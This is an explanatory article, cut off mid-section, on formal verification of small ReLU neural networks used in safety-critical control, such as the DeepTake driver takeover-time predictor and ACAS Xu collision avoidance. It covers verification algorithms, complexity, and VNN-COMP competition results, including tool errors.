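# Formal verification of small neural networks in safety-critical control: what it can and cannot establish

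## Small neural networks in control, and what a formal guarantee says

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof, found by an algorithm, that a stated property of the network holds for every input in a stated set. It works best on small networks, which suit many control tasks. Engineers have used or proposed them for advising pilots how to avoid another aircraft, keeping a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and predicting how long a driver will need to take back control. A wrong output in any of these tasks can contribute to a death, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

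### Feedforward ReLU networks

A feedforward neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called its bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, their units apply the function max(0, z), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged.

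Take a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.3. If it receives the numbers 2 and 1, the total is 1 − 2 + 0.3 = −0.7, and the unit outputs 0. If the first number rises to 4, the total is 0.3, and the unit outputs 0.3. Nothing more complicated than this happens anywhere in the hidden layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, hidden layer i computes

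zᵢ = max(0, Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is the table of the layer's weights, bᵢ the list of its biases, and zᵢ₋₁ the output of the layer before. The whole network is a function f that applies the layers one after another.

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights and biases are then fixed, and f is an ordinary function that one could in principle write out on paper. It is also piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and inside each region the network is a single linear formula. Methods for verifying ReLU networks rely heavily on this property.

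A network that classifies inputs has one output per class and assigns each input to the class with the largest output. Many such networks end with a step called softmax, which rescales the outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax keeps the outputs in the same order, so a proof about which output is largest can leave out this step.

Control networks tend to be small, partly because they need few inputs. A cruise controller can work from the gap to the next car and a couple of speeds, whereas a network that reads camera images takes in many thousands of pixels. The onboard computer may also have little memory, and the network must always respond within a fraction of a second. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is a typical case. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained a network for this in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, then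 tried to verify various safety properties of it.

### Shared control and the takeover request

The running example here is a predictor of driver behaviour for driving in which a person and a machine share control. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car continuously assists with both steering and speed, but the human is still driving and must monitor the road. At Level 3, the system handles all aspects of driving, and the human must be available to take over on request. Both levels therefore depend on someone in the driver's seat who is attentive enough to act. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) points out that people find it extremely hard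 to stay attentive while they oversee a machine.

The signal for the driver to take over from the car has several names. SAE's *Automated driving*, an early edition of the levels of driving automation, uses "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses "transition demand". Researchers who study drivers usually call it a "takeover request".

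Under the UN regulation, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, the system keeps the car in its lane at up to 60 km/h within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. When the car approaches a road outside that domain, the system must issue a takeover request early enough for an attentive driver to resume driving safely. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. Because this can mean stopping in a motorway lane, Calinescu and colleagues treat the manoeuvre as a last resort.

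Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3 automated driving is worth selling. BMW introduced it on the 7 Series in March 2024 as a €6,000 option that let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW is dropping the option, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. Mercedes had already pulled back, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), and BMW will concentrate on enhanced Level 2 systems for now. Meanwhile, Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and wants to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for an updated 2028 Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to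 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The handover problem will therefore remain, although fewer cars may have it in the next year or two than once seemed likely.

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request until the driver resumes manual control. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which the average ranges from 0.87 seconds, for braking, to 19.8 seconds, for responding to a request with a countdown. It also cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies that found shorter times when the situation was urgent, when the driver was not holding a device, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. A car that gives every driver the same warning will therefore give some of them too little. Warning everyone earlier and more often also has a drawback, because frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress, as *Considering human/machine interactions* (Pakdamanian,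 Sheng and colleagues) notes in its guidance for developers.

### DeepTake, a predictor of takeover time

DeepTake is an attempt to predict, before any request goes out, how a particular driver would respond to one. It consists of three networks, which predict whether the driver would respond at all, how long the takeover would take, and how well the driver would then handle the car. The network for takeover time is the one that matters here. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained it on data from a driving simulator. Its inputs summarise the ten seconds before a takeover request, and the published list has 21 features:

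| Source | Features |
|---|---|
| Eye tracking | gaze position, pupil size, time to first fixation, duration of fixations, sequence of fixations |
| Heart rate | three measures of how much the interval between beats varies |
| Skin response | number and height of the peaks in skin conductance, a sign of stress |
| Survey before driving | gender, a rating of mental workload, a rating of perceived stress |
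| Secondary task | conversation, phone, reading or arithmetic |
| Vehicle | distance to the lane edge on the right and on the left, distance to the hazard, steering angle, throttle angle, brake angle, speed |

Three hidden layers follow, with 23, 14 and 8 ReLU units. If each listed feature counts as one input, the network has just under a thousand weights and biases, which is tiny by the standards of current AI. It classifies takeover time as low (under 2.6 seconds), medium (2.6 to 6.1 seconds) or high (more than 6.1 seconds). Low is the best class, at least for speed. A car at 60 km/h covers about 43 metres in 2.6 seconds and about 102 metres in 6.1, so confusing low with high could matter a great deal.

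DeepTake's reported accuracy is 93%. The best of the six other machine-learning methods that Pakdamanian and colleagues tried reached 73%, and logistic regression reached 47%. When they split takeover time into five classes instead of three, DeepTake's average accuracy fell to 77%. They envisage a car that prompts the driver to pay less attention to the phone or book when the predicted takeover time is longer than the warning the car can give.

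### From test results to a specification

An accuracy of 93% on a test sample suggests that the network will misclassify about seven in a hundred new cases, provided that they resemble the test cases. It does not show which cases the network will misclassify, or how it behaves on inputs between the tested ones. Liu and colleagues describe traditional validation as the same procedure on a larger scale, evaluating the network at many points and checking whether the outputs are as desired. But with 21 features, even a grid with only ten values per feature has 10²¹ points.

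Formal verification starts from a specification, which is a set of inputs X together with a condition on the output. If Y is the set of outputs that meet the condition, the claim to prove is

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The words "for all" make the difference, and a toy network with a single input and three hidden ReLU units is enough to show it:

f(x) = 1000 · [max(0, x − 0.500) − 2 max(0, x − 0.501) + max(0, x − 0.502)].

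This function is zero everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.502, where it climbs to 1 and drops back. Let the specification be that f(x) stays below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 will get zero at all 101 points. A tester who picks a hundred points at random will miss the spike about eight times in ten. The specification is still false, because it fails at x = 0.501. An input like this, which belongs to X but whose output falls outside Y, is called a counterexample. Counterexamples are often the most useful thing a verifier produces for engineers, because they can run the network on them and see what goes wrong.

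Real networks rarely have such a neat flaw, but a ReLU network can have one, and no sample of correct answers, however large, can rule it out.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property.

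Many tools give up completeness to gain speed. Their approximations can make them miss a true property but never approve a false one. Suppose a network's outputs on X range from 0 to 3, and the specification requires them to stay below 4. Computing the exact range may take very long, so the tool computes a looser one that is certain to contain it. If the looser range is 0 to 5, the tool cannot confirm the property, because 5 exceeds 4. If it is 0 to 3.5, the tool can prove the property, and the proof is valid because the looser range includes every output the network can produce on X.

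Liu and colleagues count all the methods in their survey as sound, but only some as complete. Soundness seems more important for safety work, because an unsound verifier can give a false guarantee, while an incomplete one can only waste engineers' time by failing to prove a property that holds.

### Local robustness

The property that verifiers check most often on a classifier is local robustness: the predicted class stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input. Let x₀ be that input, let c be the class that the network assigns to it, and let ε be the distance. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

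for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c,

where f_c(x) is the output for class c. This is a specification like any other. X is the set of inputs near x₀, and Y is the set of outputs in which class c comes out on top. When a verifier has proved that the network gives a single class throughout some set of inputs, that set is a verified region.

The bars ‖ ‖ denote a measure of distance, and the claim's meaning depends on which measure is used. Under the maximum norm, a common choice, every feature may shift by up to ε at once. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the shifts may total no more than ε. The scale of the features also matters. Pakdamanian and colleagues rescaled most of DeepTake's features by their standard deviation but the heart-rate features by their range, so an ε of 0.1 lets the car's speed vary by a tenth of a standard deviation and a heart-rate measure by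 a tenth of its range. To interpret a robustness result for such a network, a reader has to convert ε back into kilometres per hour and milliseconds.

The formula also does not require c to be the correct class. A network that wrongly predicts a fast takeover for some driver, and makes the same prediction for every similar input, is still locally robust at that input.

### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

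Local robustness is an open-loop property, meaning a property of the network's outputs alone. Another open-loop property, for a cruise controller, is that the network commands the brakes whenever the gap is under 10 metres and closing at more than 5 metres per second. A closed-loop property concerns how the network and a model of the controlled system affect each other over time. The network's command changes the car's speed, which changes the gap, and the new gap becomes the network's next input. "The car never hits the one ahead" is a closed-loop property. Proving it requires a plant model, which is the set of equations that describe how the controlled system moves.

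Neither kind of property implies the other. A cruise controller may brake in every situation the open-loop rule covers, but too gently to avoid a crash. Another may break the rule and still be safe because it never lets the gap shrink to 10 metres.

Closed-loop proofs exist for cars. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a modelled highway car with a neural network controller avoids collisions with neighbouring cars, however long the trip lasts. DeepTake is a more awkward case because it does not control the car directly. Another part of the car uses its predictions to decide on alerts and speed changes, and the driver then responds to these, so a plant model would have to include the driver. Calinescu and colleagues build such a model by treating the driver as moving at random between three states (attentive, semi-attentive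 and inattentive), at rates that must be estimated from data on real drivers.

### Three views of what a proof is worth

Researchers who verify small control networks broadly agree on these definitions but disagree about how much a proof is worth. Most of their positions fit one of three views.

- Proofs about the network alone are valuable, because they settle for a whole set of inputs what tests can only sample, and because a failed proof can yield a counterexample.
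- The whole control loop must be verified, because an output is safe or dangerous only through its effect on the machine.
- Verification is one kind of evidence for a run-time safety system, which should act more cautiously wherever the proofs run out.

Calinescu and colleagues take the last of these positions on DeepTake. Their design lowers the estimate of the driver's attention whenever the sensor data falls outside the regions that a verifier found robust. The University of York, where they work, describes the wider aim in *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* as analysing neural networks and using the results directly in the design of the whole system.

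The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a proof holds for the software that runs, since most proofs assume exact real arithmetic and the car's computer rounds its results. The second is whether the proved property amounts to safety, since a prediction can be stable but wrong, or correct but of no help to the driver. The third is what simulator data and models leave untested, which affects closed-loop proofs as much as any others. *Case Study* (2019) verified a neural network controller for a racing car, then ran experiments on a real one. It found that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in some cases, all of them similar to the modelled environment.

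## How a verifier proves a property of a ReLU network

Verifiers prove a property by showing that it has no counterexample. They write the network, the input set and the negation of the property as constraints, then search for an input that satisfies all of them. If none exists, the property holds.

### The network as a list of constraints

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is large enough to show how each method works. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and the network computes

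z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

To prove that y stays below 2.25, the verifier must determine whether any x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 satisfy these equations and make y at least 2.25.

Without the two max functions this would be easy. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, either finds a solution to a list of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exists. The max functions are not linear, but each is a choice between two linear cases. Either the unit is on, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or it is off, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once the verifier has fixed that choice for every unit, only linear constraints remain. Two units give four combinations:

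| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Why y ≥ 2.25 is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | y = 2x₁ | x₁ would have to be at least 1.125 |
| on | off | y = x₁ + x₂ | the sum is at most 2 |
| off | on | y = x₁ − x₂ | h₁ is off only if both inputs are 0, so y = 0 |
| off | off | y = 0 | 0 is below 2.25 |

None of the four has a solution, and together they cover every input in the square, so the proof is complete even though the square contains infinitely many inputs.

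Local robustness takes slightly more work because its negation joins conditions with "or", one for each other class, and the verifier needs a separate search for each. To prove that DeepTake predicts a "low" takeover time throughout some region, the verifier must show that no input there gives "medium" a score at least as large as the score for "low", and then show the same for "high".

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so checking them all can require 2ⁿ linear programs for a network with n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that this worst case also occurs in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks. The methods that follow are all ways to avoid checking most of the combinations.

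### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. They used it to prove properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while the dedicated tools available at the time could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

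Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges, and the algorithm corrects these one by one. It cannot directly change a variable that an equation defines in terms of others, so it first rearranges the equation to swap that variable with one that can change without leaving its range. If a variable is out of range and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction that would correct it, the constraints have no solution.

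Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allows values that violate h = max(0, z). It treats such a violation like a value out of range. On the example, a run could go as follows.

1. All values start at 0. Since y must reach 2.25, simplex raises h₁ to its maximum of 2 and h₂ to 0.25. Every value is now in range, but z₁ and z₂ are still 0, so both ReLUs are broken.
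2. To repair the first ReLU, the solver moves x₁ and x₂ to 1, which makes z₁ equal to 2. The second is still broken, because z₂ is 0 and h₂ is 0.25.
3. To repair the second, the solver lowers x₂ to 0.75. Now z₂ is 0.25, as it should be, but z₁ has dropped to 1.75 and no longer matches h₁.
4. Lowering h₁ to 1.75 forces h₂ up to 0.5, because y must stay at 2.25, and the second ReLU is broken again.

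The repairs only move the missing 0.25 back and forth. After a few rounds, the solver stops repairing and splits on h₂. If h₂ is off, h₁ would have to contribute all 2.25, but its maximum is 2. If h₂ is on, y equals 2x₁, and x₁ would have to exceed 1, which is outside its range. Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property holds. The solver needed two cases instead of four because z₁ is never negative, so h₁ didn't need a split.

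The saving is greater on larger networks. Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs never matter to the search, and that leaving them out shrinks it by an order of magnitude or more. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps lazy repair. It also accepts other piecewise linear functions and can divide the input region among several processors to check in parallel.

### Mixed-integer encoding

A second approach hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. The encoding also needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on z, with l below zero and u above it. Four linear inequalities then replace the max function:

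h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, and since h ≥ z, we get h = z. When a = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, and since h ≥ 0, we get h = 0. In the example, z₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the last two inequalities are h₂ ≤ a and h₂ ≤ z₂ + 1 − a. The other unit needs no switch because it is always on.

An optimiser can also use this to find the largest possible y, rather than only test the limit of 2.25. The maximum is 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.25.

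The number of cases can still explode in the worst case, and Katz and colleagues saw a similar explosion when they encoded their networks as mixed-integer problems. The encoding works much better with tight values of l and u, so current tools compute these first. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team at the University of Illinois and several partners, still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

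### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation computes limits on each unit and can also prove properties by itself. The simplest version uses intervals. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, z₁ lies between 0 and 2 and z₂ between −1 and 1. Therefore h₁ is at most 2, h₂ at most 1, and y at most 3.

This takes about as much work as running the network twice, and the bound is certain to hold. But 3 is greater than 2.25, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₂. A value of 3 would need h₁ to be 2 and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, but the first requires x₂ to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0.

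Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. Instead of a range for h₂, the verifier computes a straight line that lies above the ReLU everywhere between l and u:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₂ this gives h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Together with h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ z₂, the line encloses a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent graph, so the usual name is the triangle relaxation. The same triangle appears if one takes the mixed-integer encoding and lets the switch a be any number between 0 and 1. Substituting the line into the output gives

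y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5.

The right-hand side has a maximum of 2.5, reached when both inputs are 1. That is better than 3 but still not enough. The remaining error is at that same point, where the true h₂ is 0 but the triangle allows 0.5.

Wider limits make the line a looser bound. If the limits on z₂ had been −10 and 10, the same calculation would have given y ≤ 7. In a deep network, each layer's limits are computed from those of the layers before it, so the looseness accumulates.

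CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, makes this substitution through all the layers, from the output back to the inputs. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. The α in the tool's name stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts to make the final bound as tight as it can. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication of large matrices, which graphics processors do very fast.

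Other tools pass a whole set of values forward through the network. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes, which are many-sided symmetrical shapes. Unlike intervals, zonotopes can represent the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂.

### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier can divide the problem into parts and bound each one separately. It sets aside the parts whose bounds prove the property and divides the rest again. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, makes an incomplete method complete, because once every ReLU in a part is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear there and the bound can be exact.

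In the example, only h₂ is open. When h₂ is on, y = 2x₁, and when it is off, y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, so the two branches prove the property and also give the true maximum.

The verifier could divide the inputs instead. Cutting the range of x₂ at 0.5 and 0.75 produces three strips, in which the linear bounds on y are about 2.17, 2.15 and 2.2, all below 2.25. Even plain interval bounds are enough if the strips are narrow, because the bound on a strip of width w is 2 + w.

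| Method | Parts | Highest bound on y | Proves y < 2.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 3 | no |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 2.5 | no |
| Linear bounds, x₂ cut into strips | 3 | 2.2 | yes |
| Intervals, x₂ cut into equal strips | 8 | 2.125 | yes |
| Linear bounds, split on h₂ | 2 | 2 | yes |

A tool can therefore spend its time computing better bounds or checking more parts. PyRAT generally splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. The order of the splits also matters a great deal, and much research goes into choosing the next one. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows another idea from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of on/off choices, it records the reason and can then skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

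Most verifiers first search for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards outputs that violate the property. If they find none, they try to prove the property.

### Why the problem is hard, and why small networks are easier

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check a "yes" given a short piece of evidence. Whether a property has a counterexample is a problem in NP, because the evidence can be the counterexample or the on/off pattern that leads to one. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into this one. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

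One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe makes the translation concrete. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. One way to build the network gives each clause a single hidden unit. For the clause above, the unit

max(0, 1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

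equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Two more units per variable exclude in-between values, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere between. The second output adds these up and must not exceed zero. An input that meets both conditions solves the logic puzzle. A verifier that can always say whether such an input exists can therefore solve any 3-SAT problem.

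This result concerns the worst case over all networks. DeepTake has 23 + 14 + 8 = 45 hidden ReLUs and so at most 2⁴⁵ on/off patterns, or about 35 trillion. At a thousand linear programs a second, checking them all would take more than 1,100 years. But when the input region is small, most units can be fixed as on or off before the search begins. In the example, if x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2, then z₂ is at least 0.6, both units are on, and the network is linear throughout the region. If a small region around one driver's data left ten of DeepTake's units undetermined, 1,024 patterns would remain, which would take about a second to check at the same rate. Branch-and-bound would usually need to check fewer.

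The size of the input region therefore matters as much as the size of the network. Proving that a prediction survives a small change in speed and pupil size may require no splitting. For a claim about every driver at every speed, the initial bounds are looser and most units could be either active or inactive.

The number of inputs matters because each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and these boundaries can cut a higher-dimensional space into more regions. With two inputs, 23 boundaries can create at most 277 regions. With five inputs the limit is 44,552, and with 21 inputs, as in DeepTake, it is 8,388,584, almost all of the 2²³ possible on/off patterns. Splitting the input region into boxes becomes impractical even sooner. Halving each of five inputs three times gives about 33,000 boxes, while halving each of 21 inputs three times gives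 about nine quintillion. A verifier can avoid much of this splitting by dividing only the inputs that affect the bound, as with x₂ in the example.

The competition results show the effect of input count. One set of artificial test networks has only two inputs but between 17,000 and 67 million weights and biases, many of them zero. Four of the leading tools solved all 32 problems in this set.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. The unit h₁ in the example is always on and costs the verifier nothing. A designer could replace it with

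max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) + 1,

which always has the same value but contains two open ReLUs. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, makes changes of this general kind on purpose, to create harder test problems. In principle an engineer could do the reverse and simplify a network before verifying it.

### Where the tools stand

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on hardware of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended one. One team withdrew during the evaluation, and α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT.

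The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. A newcomer called vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT came third.

Four of the benchmarks involve small networks for control. The table shows how many properties each of the top three tools proved, followed by how many it refuted with a counterexample.

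| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: collision avoidance, 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| Cersyve: safety certificates for control tasks, 2 to 6 inputs | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a quadrotor controller, 6 inputs | 80 | 68 + 12 | 68 + 12 | 0 + 8 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 |

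Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and vibecheck and PyRAT solved nearly all the problems in under six seconds each. On one of the hardest problems, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1, vibecheck 18.1, and nnenum, an older tool from Stony Brook, 67.

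An entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much of this is due to branch-and-bound. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds, with no splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu and none of the six on Cersyve, where the input set is the system's whole range of states. Bounds alone seem to prove some properties on modest regions but fail on very large ones.

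A small network can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues list only 275 parameters for the LSNC-ReLU network, fewer than for DeepTake, yet PyRAT and NNV, the third- and fifth-placed tools, proved none of its 68 true properties. The task is to show that a measure resembling energy keeps falling as a quadrotor moves, and the network includes a learned model of the quadrotor as well as the controller.

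The closest match to DeepTake in size is probably safeNLP, a benchmark for filtering text. Its networks have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and in each of its 1,080 problems the verifier must decide whether every point in a box gets the same class. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all of them within the 20-second limit per problem. DeepTake has fewer inputs and far fewer ReLUs, although they are spread over three layers. The leading tools should therefore be able to prove or disprove local robustness for DeepTake in seconds, at least for small regions.

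The top-ranked tool is not necessarily the best choice for every problem. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison of neural network verifiers, found that the best ones complement each other more than any one of them dominates. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, each solved many problems on fully connected networks that the other could not. Several tools now solve every problem as small as ACAS Xu, so at that size running more than one is more useful for catching a tool's mistakes than for solving more problems.

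### Wrong and conflicting answers

A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Such answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
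| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures combine two kinds of error with very different consequences. One is a false alarm, in which the tool reports a counterexample that does not violate the property. Agate, an early prototype, scored poorly partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, was penalized three times on ACAS Xu, each time on a property that other tools had proved. An engineer can quickly expose a false alarm by running the network on the reported input.

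The other kind is a false proof, which is much harder to notice because someone must find a real counterexample or already know the right answer. Some benchmarks are designed to expose false proofs. The 3-SAT networks come from puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable, and another set contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on that set and α,β-CROWN incurred one. Verifiers also make errors on small networks, such as those in safeNLP, where NeuralSAT incurred its other 86 penalties and nnenum incurred 54.

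A false proof could pass unnoticed on one benchmark of 200 image-recognition problems, because its designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, in about a second each, and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and often needed far longer. On a different benchmark, ACT incurred penalties on seven of the eight false properties. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the full score is weak evidence that they are.

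SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, is unsound by design. It samples the network at many points, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if these extremes stay within limits. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported that 115 properties hold, and all 115 reports were correct. It could still miss a narrow spike in the output, like the hidden peak in the toy network.

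Two tools can also contradict each other without penalty. On the adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, and vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. That makes 51 verdicts on 50 problems, so a proof and a counterexample must both have earned points on at least one problem. A rule about rounding probably explains this. If a counterexample misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the organisers give it full points but do not use it to overturn another tool's proof. For a property this close to the limit, the verdict depends on how the computer rounds.

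A verifier could remove much of the doubt by writing out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. In the worked example, the proof would be very short. It would name the split on h₂ and give one contradiction for each branch: 2x₁ ≥ 2.25 with x₁ ≤ 1, and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.25 with both inputs at most 1. The checker would only need to add up inequalities, and nobody would have to trust the search that found them. The proof grows with the number of branches, so it is easiest to produce for the small networks and regions that verifiers already handle best. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

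## The view that proofs about the network alone are worth having

A proof about the network alone needs no model of the aircraft, the road or the driver, which is a large part of the appeal of such open-loop proofs. Every model of a vehicle or a person is partly wrong, whereas the verifier works with the network's actual weights. If it proves that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead, the result holds for any aircraft that carries the network, whoever operates it.

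Katz and colleagues argued for such proofs using the example of collision avoidance for drones. The avoidance logic had earlier been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, a method they considered insufficient for a neural network. John Grese, Corina Păsăreanu and Erfan Pakdamanian applied the same approach to driver takeover in *Formal Analysis of a Neural Network Predictor in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving* (2021). Both groups worked with networks small enough for a complete verifier, which can usually either prove a property or find a counterexample.

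Supporters of this view need only argue that a proof about the network is worth having even if nobody ever verifies the rest of the system. They don't have to claim that the proof makes the aircraft or the car safe.

### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of a table

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing a successor family called ACAS X. Its designers treat an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and compute the best response to each situation in advance. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises only horizontal turns.

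The computed responses for ACAS Xu fill a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster. Together these take up less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs, 50 in each of six hidden layers, and about 13,300 weights and biases, roughly fourteen times as many as DeepTake has.

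Seven quantities describe an encounter between the drone and an intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically, in seconds
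- a_prev, the previous advisory

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

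### What the verifier proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them, φ₃, concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone:

for all x with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, f_j(x) < f_COC(x) for at least one other advisory j.

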